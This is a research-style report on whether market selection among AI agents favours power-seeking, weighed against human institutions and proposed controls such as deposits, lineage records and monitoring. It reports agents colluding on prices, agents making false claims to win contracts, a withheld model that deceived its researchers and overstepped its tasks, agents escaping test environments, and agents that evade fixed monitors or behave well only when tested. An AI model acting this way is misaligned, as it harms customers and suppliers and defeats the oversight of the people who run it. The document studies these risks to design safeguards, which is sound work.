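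An anonymous player in a large group also can't punish anyone in particular, whereas a player in a repeated two-player game can respond to betrayal by withdrawing cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Its populations followed a Moran process, in which fitter agents are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces a random agent. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. An open market for agents resembles the two-player game when a client and a supplier deal with each other repeatedly, and the large-group game when hundreds of agents share a platform's capacity.

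### Instructions that hold prices up

Colluding sellers gain some power over their customers because together they set the prices. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents set prices in a simulated market without communicating. Both used the same strategic instructions, which another model revised three times to raise profits after reading the records of four markets. That model was told not to use the instructions to pass secrets.

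Prices were above the competitive level before any revision, and total profit did not change significantly afterwards. But the agents coordinated more steadily, with each agent's profit moving closer to what it would earn if one firm controlled both products. This pattern carried over to four unfamiliar markets. The evidence is modest, since the third version of the instructions differed from the original with a p-value of 0.03, which is weak given that three versions were compared. The instructions are also ambiguous. The second version recommended matching a competitor's price increases, while the third called a clear discount the most dependable source of profit.

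Variants did not compete in Tian's set-up, because both sellers always had the same instructions and each revision replaced the last, whether or not it had earned more. Instead, a deployer's tool for improving profits also makes collusion steadier. This is directed revision, which is a transmission effect in Price's equation. Because the sellers shared instructions, the result is better evidence of what might happen if many deployers used the same optimiser than of what independent rivals would learn.

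### How far have researchers measured power-seeking?

The experiments leave little doubt that selection can change populations of AI agents within a few dozen rounds. Agents were often more deceptive when their success depended on persuading someone who could not check their claims. No experiment measured power-seeking while the agents' success determined what was copied.

| Study | Did success determine what was copied? | Closest thing to power-seeking |
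|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | None |
| Ying and colleagues | No, one bidder revised itself | False claims to win contracts |
| El and Zou | Yes, through training on winning messages | False and populist claims |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Paying to destroy another agent's resources |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Taking more from a shared stock |
| Tian | No, one set of instructions served both sellers | Joint control of prices |

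The entry for Vallinder and Hughes comes from a second version of their game, in which a donor could spend resources to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and impoverished their whole population. Claude agents almost never did, and they became richer on average than they had without the option. Punishment gives an agent some power over others, but the study did not distinguish punishment of cheats from attempts to dominate.

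Taking from a shared stock comes closest to the definition of power-seeking but doesn't meet it. An agent that grabs from the stock in Willis and colleagues' game leaves less for others, but it can't decide who gets the rest or make them do anything in return. It also grabs because its user asked it to be selfish. Selection therefore spreads a choice made by users, which would more readily count as power-seeking by deployers than by agents.

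Other simulations include aggression or hoarding but lack some part of selection. *Human Values Matter* detected power-seeking in communities of 25 agents that worked in shared factories and could give, attack or merge. The researchers assigned the agents' values and varied how many agents held each one. Communities that valued power stayed smaller, with an abrupt change when about three quarters of the agents held that value. This measures how power-seeking affects a whole community, but a trait that shrinks a community can still spread within it if the agents that have it do better than their neighbours.

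In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks disappeared when agents competed to reproduce instead of to survive. The agents had no behavioural instructions to inherit, so this was the model's response to different rules, not an evolved change. The result suggests that what agents compete for can matter as much as how hard they compete. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that agents gathered energy and reproduced without being told to. Most reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, while some built up larger reserves first. Saving energy is power-seeking only if others come to depend on the reserves.

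*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) has more of the parts needed to test whether selection favors power-seeking. Its agents can hunt, share, rob, fight and reproduce. Their offspring inherit a moral type without mutation, which rules out the bias that rewriting can introduce, although chance can still change the mix of moral types. But the inherited trait is a moral type rather than a tendency to seek power, and robbing another agent for food is not the same as gaining control over it.

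A direct test could combine existing methods. Azarm and Wei's five AI judges read an agent's original instructions and its full log of commands and reasoning, so they can distinguish installing monitoring software on request from installing it unprompted. The judges tended to flag too much, so Azarm and Wei corrected the scores against human labels. An experimenter could apply such judges to every agent in a market like Pilgrim and colleagues', give the agents jobs that let them take more access than they need, and run a neutral condition for comparison.

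The experiment would have to be much larger, though. Suppose half of 20 agents seek power and two agents are replaced each round. If power-seekers are 5% more likely to be copied, their share should rise by about three percentage points in 25 rounds. Chance alone would typically move that share by about 24 points in a single run, and the average of ten runs by nearly eight. It would take more than 250 runs for the expected rise to be twice its standard error. Ten runs with 512 agents each, the population size Willis and colleagues used, would be almost as precise if a tenth of the agents were still replaced each round.

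## Which institutions keep power-seekers from rising among people?

Nobody has yet measured selection for power-seeking among AI agents, but people have spent centuries trying to keep one another from gaining too much power. Some of their institutions affect who comes forward, while others affect who wins, what winners do in office, or how much the people beneath them will tolerate. Researchers who test these institutions usually measure education, corruption or selfishness, not love of power, so most of the evidence is indirect.

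### Inviting different people to run

In a 2022 Gallup survey in Pakistan, 81% of respondents agreed that people enter politics to gain influence and status, and only 28% agreed that they do it to serve their community. Gulzar and Khan (2024), in *Good Politicians*, tested whether describing political office differently would attract different candidates. Before the 2015 village council elections, field workers invited 9,310 men in 192 villages to consider running. In 72 villages they stressed that councillors can help the community, and in another 72 they stressed respect, status and influence. In the other 48 they gave only basic facts about the election.

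| What the field workers stressed | Men who ran | Men who won a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Respect, status and influence | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Basic facts only | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Helping the community | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be due to chance, though the comparisons with the middle row are less certain. A year later, the gap between council spending and what residents wanted was 13% smaller in villages that heard about helping the community than in those that heard about status. Residents were also 12 percentage points more likely to express trust in state institutions, according to J-PAL's *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan*.

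The choice of appeal affected who ran when field workers made the appeal at a public meeting, but had no detectable effect when they made it only in private conversations. That may be because neighbours urged men they considered public-spirited to run, or because men liked being seen to run for good reasons.

A village meeting costs little to hold, but anyone can talk about serving the public. Gulzar and Khan warn that an appeal to public service could give selfish people cover for entering politics. The budget results suggest that this was not the main effect in these villages, where many voters know the candidates personally. Ambitious people could exploit the appeal more easily in a national campaign, where voters have little besides a candidate's words to judge by.

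### Salaries and opportunities to steal

Pay also affects who runs. A 2000 amendment to Brazil's constitution capped local legislators' salaries at levels that rise in steps with a town's population. Towns just above the first step paid about 21% more than towns just below it but were otherwise similar. *Motivating Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) uses these jumps to estimate that 50% higher pay brings 0.72 more candidates per seat. It also adds 0.31 years to the average schooling of candidates and 0.47 years to that of the winners. The average Brazilian adult had 6.5 years of schooling.

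Larger budgets have the opposite effect on candidates. Federal transfers to Brazilian towns also rise in steps with population, and *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compared towns on either side of each step. It found that a 10% increase in transfers raised the incidence of severe corruption by 7.3 percentage points, cut the share of challengers with a college degree by 2.7 points, and raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points.

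Higher salaries help attract able people to office because, as in Caselli and Morelli's model, they make up for the better jobs those people give up. The chance to steal attracts able people less than others, because they have more valuable careers to lose in a scandal. Suppose a mayor who steals 10 units has a 10% chance of being caught. If an able mayor would lose 60 units from exposure and a less able one would lose 20, the theft is worth 10 − 6 = 4 units to the able mayor and 10 − 2 = 8 to the less able one.

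In Brollo and colleagues' model, a mayor with a larger budget can take more before voters notice. This attracts less able challengers, which lets the mayor take even more. Consistent with this, they found that extra transfers raised corruption more where the challengers were less educated.

The pattern has exceptions. Dal Bó and Finan report that when the European Parliament equalised its members' salaries, one group of researchers found that higher pay resulted in members having attended lower-quality colleges, because those with weaker degrees had become keener to stay. Another researcher used different measures and found no significant effect. In India, a new payment system cut theft from two welfare programmes by about 40%, but the village heads elected afterwards were less educated than those in areas without it.

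Higher salaries cost taxpayers money, and their effect on power-seekers is uncertain. They could reduce the share of candidates who love power by attracting ordinary people to run. In Brazil, higher pay drew more candidates, but the results don't show what those candidates wanted, and educated professionals can enjoy power too. A determined power-seeker can also outspend the new competitors. Among winning candidates in Brazil, 50% higher pay raised campaign spending by about 19%. Reducing opportunities to steal makes office less attractive to thieves, but does little to deter people who want power for its own sake.

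### Choice by voters and parties

Voters can reject a power-seeker only if somebody else has a real chance of winning. Dal Bó and Finan describe a study by Galasso and Nannicini of Italian members of parliament from 1994 to 2006. Members from closely contested districts had more schooling, higher earnings before entering politics and more experience in local government, and they missed fewer votes. Galasso and Nannicini attribute this to parties sending strong candidates to the districts they might lose and giving safe seats to loyalists.

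However, a well-educated electorate could produce both close races and able politicians. Dal Bó and Finan raise this problem and also suspect that studies finding no benefit from competition are less likely to be published. An experiment in Afghanistan provides firmer evidence, because researchers randomly assigned how villages would elect their councils. Some villages voted as a whole, while others voted in separate districts. Dal Bó and Finan interpret the district system as limiting competition. The villages that voted as a whole chose more educated councillors.

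None of these researchers tested whether competition keeps out people who love power. It might even favour them, since dominant people are more likely to emerge as leaders in small groups. A hard-fought race also takes more time and money, which the people who want office most are the most willing to spend.

Parties could judge motives better than voters do, because party members see for years how an ambitious colleague treats other people. But party leaders may care more about loyalty. Gulzar and Khan note that Pakistani parties seldom hold internal elections and usually reward loyalists with party offices. After a quota in Sweden made women and men alternate on party lists, the men who won seats were more competent, as measured by their earning capacity. This may be because leaders had been protecting mediocre men and no longer had room for all of them.

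Dal Bó and Finan list party recruitment among the biggest gaps in this research. The five-country survey of would-be candidates offers little reassurance, since people low in honesty-humility were more likely to have been asked to run. A patient power-seeker can pass a loyalty test by serving the party leader faithfully until there is a chance to replace him.

### Choosing leaders by lot

Choosing officials by lottery gives nobody a reason to campaign, flatter or bribe. Classical Athens used lotteries to fill its council, its courts and many of its offices. Other cities combined lotteries with judgements of merit. Venice alternated rounds of voting and drawing lots to choose its head of state, the Doge. At the University of Basel, powerful families had been placing their own people in professorships. In 1718 the university began choosing each new professor by lot from a shortlist of up to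 three.

Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tried the Basel method on 864 students in Zurich. They divided the students into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a general-knowledge test. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer became leader. In another third, a lottery among all six members chose the leader. In the rest, the lottery included only the three highest scorers.

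The leader then chose how to divide money within the group. An equal division gave everyone 210 points, and the default gave the leader 220 and each follower 190. The leader could instead take 270 and leave each follower 130, or take 370 and leave each follower 10. The selfish choices also reduced the group's total, from 1,260 points under the equal division to 420 under the most selfish one.

Berger and colleagues expected that winning a contest would encourage overconfident leaders to abuse their position, while being chosen by lottery would remind them that they had been lucky. They counted leaders who overestimated their own test scores as overconfident. After statistical adjustment, they estimated that highly overconfident leaders made a selfish choice 42.3% of the time after a contest, 32.4% after a simple lottery and 10.2% after a lottery among shortlisted candidates.

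| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices, overconfident leaders | Selfish choices, other leaders | Selfish choices, all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |

The shortlist lottery restrained overconfident leaders, but other leaders behaved worse under it, and the total abuse of power hardly changed. Berger and colleagues set the other leaders aside because they define hubris as something only overconfident people can have. But followers lose the same amount whoever takes their money, so the experiment gives little reason to think that lotteries reduce abuse of power overall. It would support using lotteries where most candidates are overconfident, which may be true of chief executives.

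Lotteries also select somewhat less competent leaders than contests do. Leaders who won the contest answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn by lot from the shortlist answered about three and a half more. The difference would probably be greater in a larger group, where the best candidate is further above average.

Lotteries may change who gains power more than they change how leaders behave, but this depends on who is in the draw. In the invented election earlier, five people who love power made up 5% of the population but half of the candidates. A lottery among those candidates would pick a power-lover half the time, while a lottery among all citizens would do so only 5% of the time, provided that nobody could refuse. If the draw were from a shortlist, a power-seeker could fill it with allies. He could also become a permanent adviser to a succession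 of inexperienced winners who depend on him.

### Elections, term limits and audits

Once someone holds power, the prospect of another election can restrain them. The Brazilian government chose towns at random and audited how they had spent federal money. Dal Bó and Finan report that Ferraz and Finan used these audits to estimate that about 80% of mayors had engaged in some form of corruption, at a cost of $550 million a year. According to Brollo and colleagues, Ferraz and Finan also found that towns had less corruption if their mayor could run again, and that mayors whom the auditors exposed as corrupt were less likely to win re-election.

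These findings show a drawback of term limits. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, which limits how long any of them can build up personal control. But a mayor in her second term can't run again, so the risk of losing re-election doesn't deter her from stealing. In a 2011 paper on the audits, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could run again stole 27% less than mayors who could not.

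Term limits also do little to stop families from holding on to power, because a politician who has to step down can keep much of her influence by passing the seat to a relative. Dal Bó and Finan report that in the Philippines, candidates who narrowly won their first election were about five times as likely to have a relative in office later as candidates who narrowly lost. In the United States, members of Congress who served longer were also more likely to have relatives enter Congress after them.

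Another weakness of elections is that they give power-seekers a reason to wait. The threat of defeat makes it harder for voters to tell a mayor who behaves well out of conviction from one who does so only to win reelection. The difference may appear only once the mayor no longer fears defeat.

Audits provide information that elections don't, and a government can afford them by choosing towns at random. Suppose auditors visit 5% of towns each year and always find any theft. Over a four-year term, a mayor has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% chance of being audited. To deter a theft worth 100, the penalty has to exceed 100/0.185, or about 540. If auditors visited 20% of towns each year, the chance would rise to 59% and a penalty of 170 would be enough. A government can therefore spend less on auditors if it sets heavier penalties, as long as it actually imposes them.

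In Brazil, voters deliver part of the punishment for corruption, and a mayor can weaken it. Brollo and colleagues found signs that voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the population thresholds for more federal funding, where the mayor had more money to spend. Mayors can't predict when a random audit will come, but they can still know what auditors will examine. A mayor who wants control more than money can give jobs to followers and make local businesses depend on his goodwill without stealing anything that would appear in the accounts.

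### When challengers stay out

An election restrains an incumbent only if somebody is willing to run against her. But *Challenger entry and electoral accountability* (Morrier, 2025) shows with a mathematical model that making it easier to run doesn't always improve accountability.

In his model, the incumbent chooses between two policies, one of which is more likely to be right. An able incumbent knows which is right, but a less able one has to guess, so she should choose the one more likely to be right. However, because only an able politician would have good reason to choose the less likely policy, a less able one may choose it just to look able. A challenger sees her decision and runs if his chance of winning exceeds c, the cost of running as a share of what he expects to gain from office.

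Suppose the incumbent looks good enough for voters to re-elect her unless her lack of ability comes to light. If there is a chance q that her true ability becomes public before the election, and the challenger believes she is able with probability κ, his chance of winning is

q × (1 − κ).

If q is 50% and c is 20%, the challenger stays out once he is at least 60% sure that the incumbent is able. She then has a reason to choose bad policies to make him that sure. If c rises to 30%, he stays out at 40%, so she needs less of a reputation to deter him and may have less reason to choose bad policies. Higher barriers to entry therefore lead to better policy in some cases, but in others they lead to worse policy, and voters also lose the chance to replace a weak incumbent because no one runs against her.

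Morrier's politicians want the same policies as voters while they are in office, so their only fault is posturing. An incumbent who wants to dominate other people would do more harm with a safe seat, so high barriers are riskier than they appear in the model. She could also use the strategy in the model and spend her first term trying to look unbeatable. But low barriers let in power-seekers along with everyone else.

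### Resistance from below

All of these institutions need officials to run them, and a power-seeker can try to capture the officials. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that people controlled would-be dominators long before there were officials. He compared ethnographic accounts of small societies around the world, many of them bands of foragers, where no man could give orders to the others. Boehm concluded that these societies were equal because everyone else joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate, not because nobody wanted to. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, since the group dominates its strongest members.

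In his account, the group starts with mild measures and becomes harsher if they fail. People gossip about a man who boasts or gives orders, then mock him or ignore what he says. If he persists, they may move away without him or drive him out, and in extreme cases they kill him. Some groups act before any trouble starts. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittled a hunter's kill, however large, so that success would not make him arrogant.

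People can restrain a bully only if they act together. Suppose a bully does 5 units of harm to each of 20 people, and stopping him requires the people who confront him to bear 10 units of harm in total. Nobody gains by confronting him alone, because that person would bear 10 units to avoid 5, although the group would avoid 100. If all 20 share the harm equally, each bears half a unit and avoids 5. Gossip helps people act together because it lets them find out, with little effort or risk, whether others are also angry.

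Other anthropologists doubt that resistance explains so much. Mobile foragers own and store little, so a would-be ruler has few goods to control, and people who dislike him can leave. Equality might then need little enforcement. Foragers who could store food, such as the salmon-fishing peoples of North America's Pacific coast, often had nobles and slaves. Singh and Glowacki argued in 2022 that prehistoric societies were probably more varied than the small egalitarian bands that anthropologists often take as their model. Equality among men could also coexist with men's control over women. Boehm describes what people did, but he has no comparison to show what would have happened if they had not resisted.

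The two explanations may work together, since it is easier to resist someone who controls nothing that people need. But resistance from below has serious flaws. A group can turn on someone who is merely talented or unpopular, and it has no court to correct the mistake. A clever power-seeker can avoid provoking the group by acting modestly, sharing generously and making others feel indebted to him. He can also form a coalition and accuse his rivals of being the bullies. He is harder to resist in a large society, because most of the people he harms don't know one another and may never discover that they have the same complaint.

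## Which rules could do the same for AI agents?

On a market for AI agents, the victims of a power-seeker don't have to find one another, because the operator can record every job and every complaint in one place. Operators and deployers can also read an agent's instructions, wipe its memory or delete its copies, which no government can do to a politician. Researchers have proposed many rules that use these abilities. Most have not been put into practice, and no experiment has shown that any of them reduces power-seeking in a population of agents, so the case for them rests mainly on how selection works and on the human precedents.

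### Identity, deposits and liability

Most proposals for controlling entry start by establishing who owns each agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent an unforgeable identifier and listing it in a central directory with the verified legal identity of its owner. No agent could enter the market without an identifier, including agents that other agents create.

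Identification helps others recognise power-seekers, though it doesn't keep them out. In the earlier example, a deployer that owns a supply business enters a purchasing agent to steer orders to itself. If the client can look up the agent's owner, it can see the conflict of interest before it hires the agent. A regulator could also add up the market shares of all of one deployer's agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses a further problem, the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities. As a defence, a market could require proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Companies are harder to count than people because one owner can set up many subsidiaries.

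Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents put up a deposit before they accept high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

A deposit costs careful deployers much less than an entry fee of the same size because they get it back. Suppose a deployer can make an extra $200 by misusing a client's accounts, and the overseer catches half of such cases. Any deposit above $400 makes misuse unprofitable on average. At 6% a year, an honest deployer gives up about $2 a month in interest on $400. But if the overseer wrongly blames an honest deployer's agent on one job in twenty, the deployer also loses an average of $20 per job.

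Deposits deter the misuse of power better than they deter the pursuit of it, because an agent that openly asks for control it doesn't need hasn't broken any rule that would cost it the deposit.

Liability can protect people who have no say in whether an agent gets hired. If a purchasing agent squeezes suppliers that depend on it, its client may be pleased. Suppose this earns the deployer an extra $5 on each job and costs the suppliers $8. If the suppliers can recover their losses in three cases out of four, the deployer pays them $6 on average, which is more than it gained, so it has no reason to copy the agent.

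Proving who caused the harm may be difficult. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible causes, including faults in the underlying model, malicious requests from users, and misalignment that arises only when agents interact. It recommends that courts treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a corporation. Tomašev and colleagues also propose insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents and no cover for those without adequate controls. Insurers would need a record of past losses to set these premiums well, and AI agents are too new to have a long one.

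### A model that OpenAI withheld

Screening before release can stop a power-seeking model before any deployer builds an agent on it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to earn certificates for resisting attacks and to renew them as tests improve. They also want authorised people to be able to stop any agent reliably. For now, developers do much of the screening themselves.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and tried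 to act beyond its assigned tasks. Acting beyond the task is part of the definition of power-seeking, but these accounts don't establish whether the model's extra actions gave it control over anything that others depended on.

The decision counts against the idea that competition always overrides a developer's caution. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. A developer with nothing else to offer would have more to lose from the same decision and would be a harder test of the idea. OpenAI also ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, so another company could have released a similar model.

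Gangwar adds that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. If models that work better unaided also tend to overstep their tasks more, a developer that selects for the first trait should expect more of the second. One model is not enough to establish a correlation, but screening matters most in cases like this, because customers would have paid for a model that works unaided and also got one that oversteps.

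A developer that rejects one model will usually train another, and repeated attempts weaken a test. If a test misses one bad model in ten and its errors are independent, a developer that submits five bad models in turn has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. A developer can avoid this by finding out why the first model failed and by using tests that played no part in training. GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model, cheated in only 0.8% of runs on Gray Swan's private test. This suggests that, at least for cheating, OpenAI did more than teach the model to pass the company's own tests.

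### Control over copying

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several ways Müller and colleagues propose to keep evolution in the breeder scenario. A person would have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would record and review the origins of adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model, and of merges, which combine the parameters of several models. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, the three researchers describe this as treating model variants "as genetic material".

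Price's equation shows how thorough the review has to be. If seeking power gives agents a copying advantage of a, reviewers have to catch more than

a / (1 + a)

of the power-seekers' copies for the trait to become rarer. The table assumes that reviewers delete every power-seeking copy they catch and never delete an honest one by mistake.

| Copying advantage | Share of power-seeking copies to catch | Share of all copies to review if reviewers spot half |
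|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 100% |

If power-seeking agents leave twice as many copies as other agents, and reviewers recognise only half of the power-seekers they examine, the reviewers have to examine every copy to keep power-seeking from spreading.

Wiping an agent's memory between jobs is a simpler measure, because nobody has to identify the bad agents first. In Cahyono's experiment, it ended the collusion in every case. But it removes only what an agent has learned on the job, and the deployer loses useful experience along with the bad habits.

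### When does a system need these controls?

A regulator who wants to restrict copying has to decide which systems to restrict. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of whether an AI system and everything around it form a working evolutionary loop. The assessment covers five properties, and the right-hand column shows how an ordinary market for purchasing agents could have all of them.

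| Property | How it might appear in a market |
|---|---|
| Replication | A program enters new copies of last week's highest earner |
| Inheritance | Copies keep the original's instructions and memory |
| Variation | A model rewrites the instructions for each copy |
| Selection pressure | Customers' payments determine which agent earns the most |
| Access to the environment | Agents can spend money and log in to suppliers' systems |

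None of this requires an agent to escape or secretly copy itself. Testing only the underlying model would miss the loop, because most of it lies in the deployer's program and the market.

Rana and Singh would then link the release of powerful agents to limits on what the agents can do and requirements for their developers. Agents could not obtain cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised. Developers would sign each variant so that they could revoke it, run agents in isolated environments, and have an independent party log risky actions. Developers would also specify shutdown tests in advance and check that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

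These limits mainly guard against loss of control and might not affect market selection. A deployer could personally approve ten more copies of the most profitable agent every week without breaking any of them, and a power-seeking agent could still spread this way. Rana and Singh's letter reports no data and gives no numbers for its thresholds, such as how much replication is too much or how many of the five properties justify intervention.

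Their most useful proposal may be the lineage record, which would show which earlier version each agent's instructions, memory, tools and adapters came from. Suppose every copy leaves two more in each round. An agent found to be dangerous after ten rounds would have 1,024 descendants in the latest round, and the lineage record would show where they are. It would also give the number of copies each agent left, one of the two quantities in the covariance term of Price's equation. By testing a sample of the agents for power-seeking, a regulator could then estimate whether power-seekers were leaving more copies than others.

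### Paying for results without paying for control

Customers and platforms can also change what makes an agent successful. Tomašev and colleagues propose using programs called smart contracts to withhold payment until an agent's work meets agreed conditions. These conditions could cover how the agent worked as well as what it delivered, for instance by forbidding it to use certain data. Ordinary software can't assess the quality of more complicated work, such as a supplier agreement, so an AI judge would do it. Agents might try to manipulate these judges, so Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide them.

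Payment rules can matter a great deal. In the arithmetic markets, accuracy rose when errors cost money and collapsed when only long answers cost money. Paying for verified results should therefore help against agents that win work with false promises, but it could also favour power-seekers if control helps them deliver those results. For example, an agent that makes suppliers dependent on it may get the lowest prices, and a judge who checks only prices will pass it.

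A market can deal with this by making extra control unavailable or unprofitable. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role that determines what it may do. A buyer might be able to place orders but not lock other people out of the supplier accounts. They also propose taxing agents for harm to others, as governments tax pollution. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding data that is 95% redundant to a shared database, because repetitive data makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. A market could similarly charge agents for access they hold but don't use. If unneeded access is worth $30 a month to an agent, a $40 charge would remove the incentive to ask for it. Setting the right charge would be harder than measuring repetition, because the value of control depends on what the agent could do with it.

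Safety measures can put honest agents at a disadvantage. Extra checks take time and computing power, so an agent that runs them could lose jobs wherever customers reward speed, as they did in Microsoft's simulated market. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. That would work for risks to the customer, such as theft, but customers have less reason to pay extra for an agent that treats suppliers well.

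### Reputation and the freedom to refuse

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes how an agent could carry its reputation from one market to another. After a job, the marketplace gives the agent a digitally signed record, and the next customer checks the signature. These records are only as trustworthy as the marketplace that issues them. Regulators could revoke the records of agents that break the rules.

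Reputation has little effect on a deployer that can abandon a bad name. Suppose a deployer can gain $500 by misusing a client's accounts, after which nobody will hire that agent. If it can enter the same agent under a new name and earns $40 a week less for ten weeks while it rebuilds trust, it still comes out $100 ahead. A $150 charge for each new identity would deter it, but honest newcomers would have to pay the charge too. Attaching the reputation to the verified owner avoids charging newcomers, as long as the owner can't escape that reputation by setting up a new company.

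A reputation for getting results may also reward power-seekers. Suppliers and competitors would need a way to add complaints to an agent's record, because they are the people it is most likely to harm. Competitors might lie about a rival, so someone would have to check the complaints.

Customers and other agents can use such a record to refuse to deal with a power-seeker, as foragers ignored or abandoned a would-be chief. Tomašev and colleagues recommend studying how such "levelling mechanisms" could become rules for agents. Refusal works only if there is someone else to deal with, which is one reason to adopt the open standards that *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends. These would let agents from different providers find one another and trade. Customers also lose less by leaving an agent that has become too demanding if they can take their records with them.

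The closest experimental evidence is mixed. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, letting agents punish each other helped populations of Claude agents and ruined populations of Gemini agents. Refusing to trade is milder than destroying someone's resources, but a group of established agents could also use it to shut out an honest competitor.

### Limits on size

In the simple model of growth and control, seeking control benefited an agent only once its market share was large enough, a quarter in the main example. Capping market share below that level would remove the incentive. Tomašev and colleagues propose taxes and other measures to prevent any agent, owner or group of agents from gaining an outsized share of power and computing. They would also flag for inspection any that seek power excessively.

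*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes corrective taxes and interventions based on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares, with each share expressed as a percentage. Its value depends on whether a regulator calculates those shares by agent or by owner.

| Market | HHI by agent | HHI by owner |
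|---|---|---|
| 100 agents with 1% each, all with different owners | 100 | 100 |
| 100 agents with 1% each, 25 of them with the same owner | 100 | 700 |
| 5 agents with 20% each, all with different owners | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 agents with a third each, all with different owners | 3,333 | 3,333 |

In the second market, one owner holds a quarter of the business, enough to reach the threshold in the model. Yet the index, even when calculated by owner, is far below 1,800, the level at which a market counts as highly concentrated under American merger guidelines. A limit on the largest owner's share would catch this case, but the index might not.

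An agent may have grown because it serves customers well, and a limit on its size would force some of them to use a worse one. A market-wide limit also can't prevent a small agent from gaining complete control over one client's accounts. Role-based permissions are more useful for that.

### What regulators can do now

The European Union has the most developed powers described here, but they apply mainly to companies that develop models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, The Next Web reports. It can fine a company just for refusing to provide information, wherever the company has its headquarters. It can also order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission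 says that providers of the most advanced models must notify it about those models, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks the models create.

The first cases concern agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests under these powers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

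The AI Act exempts research, so it is unclear how far the law applies to a developer's own tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption covers these incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the Commission's plans who say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

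A deployer who tells an ordinary model to seek control is largely outside these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, not to deployers of high-risk AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, a purchasing agent may not count as high-risk. This gap in coverage is serious if instructions cause more power-seeking than models do.

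The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Market operators could handle much of the routine enforcement. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes automated overseers that monitor every transaction, a second automated layer that can freeze accounts and gather evidence, and human experts for the hardest cases. The second layer matters because it can filter out false alarms before they reach the experts. Suppose 100 of a million daily transactions are abusive, and the first layer catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It then produces about 1,090 alarms, of which only 8% are real. If the second layer dismisses nine in ten false alarms and no real ones, the experts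 receive about 190 cases, and nearly half of those are real.

### Do tests reward looking harmless?

Any rule that relies on tests gives an advantage to agents that behave well only when tested. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below fixed limits, for instance by spreading out a burst of transactions that would otherwise trigger an alarm. They propose changing the measures and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. That makes a test harder to prepare for, but it doesn't help if agents can tell they are being tested.

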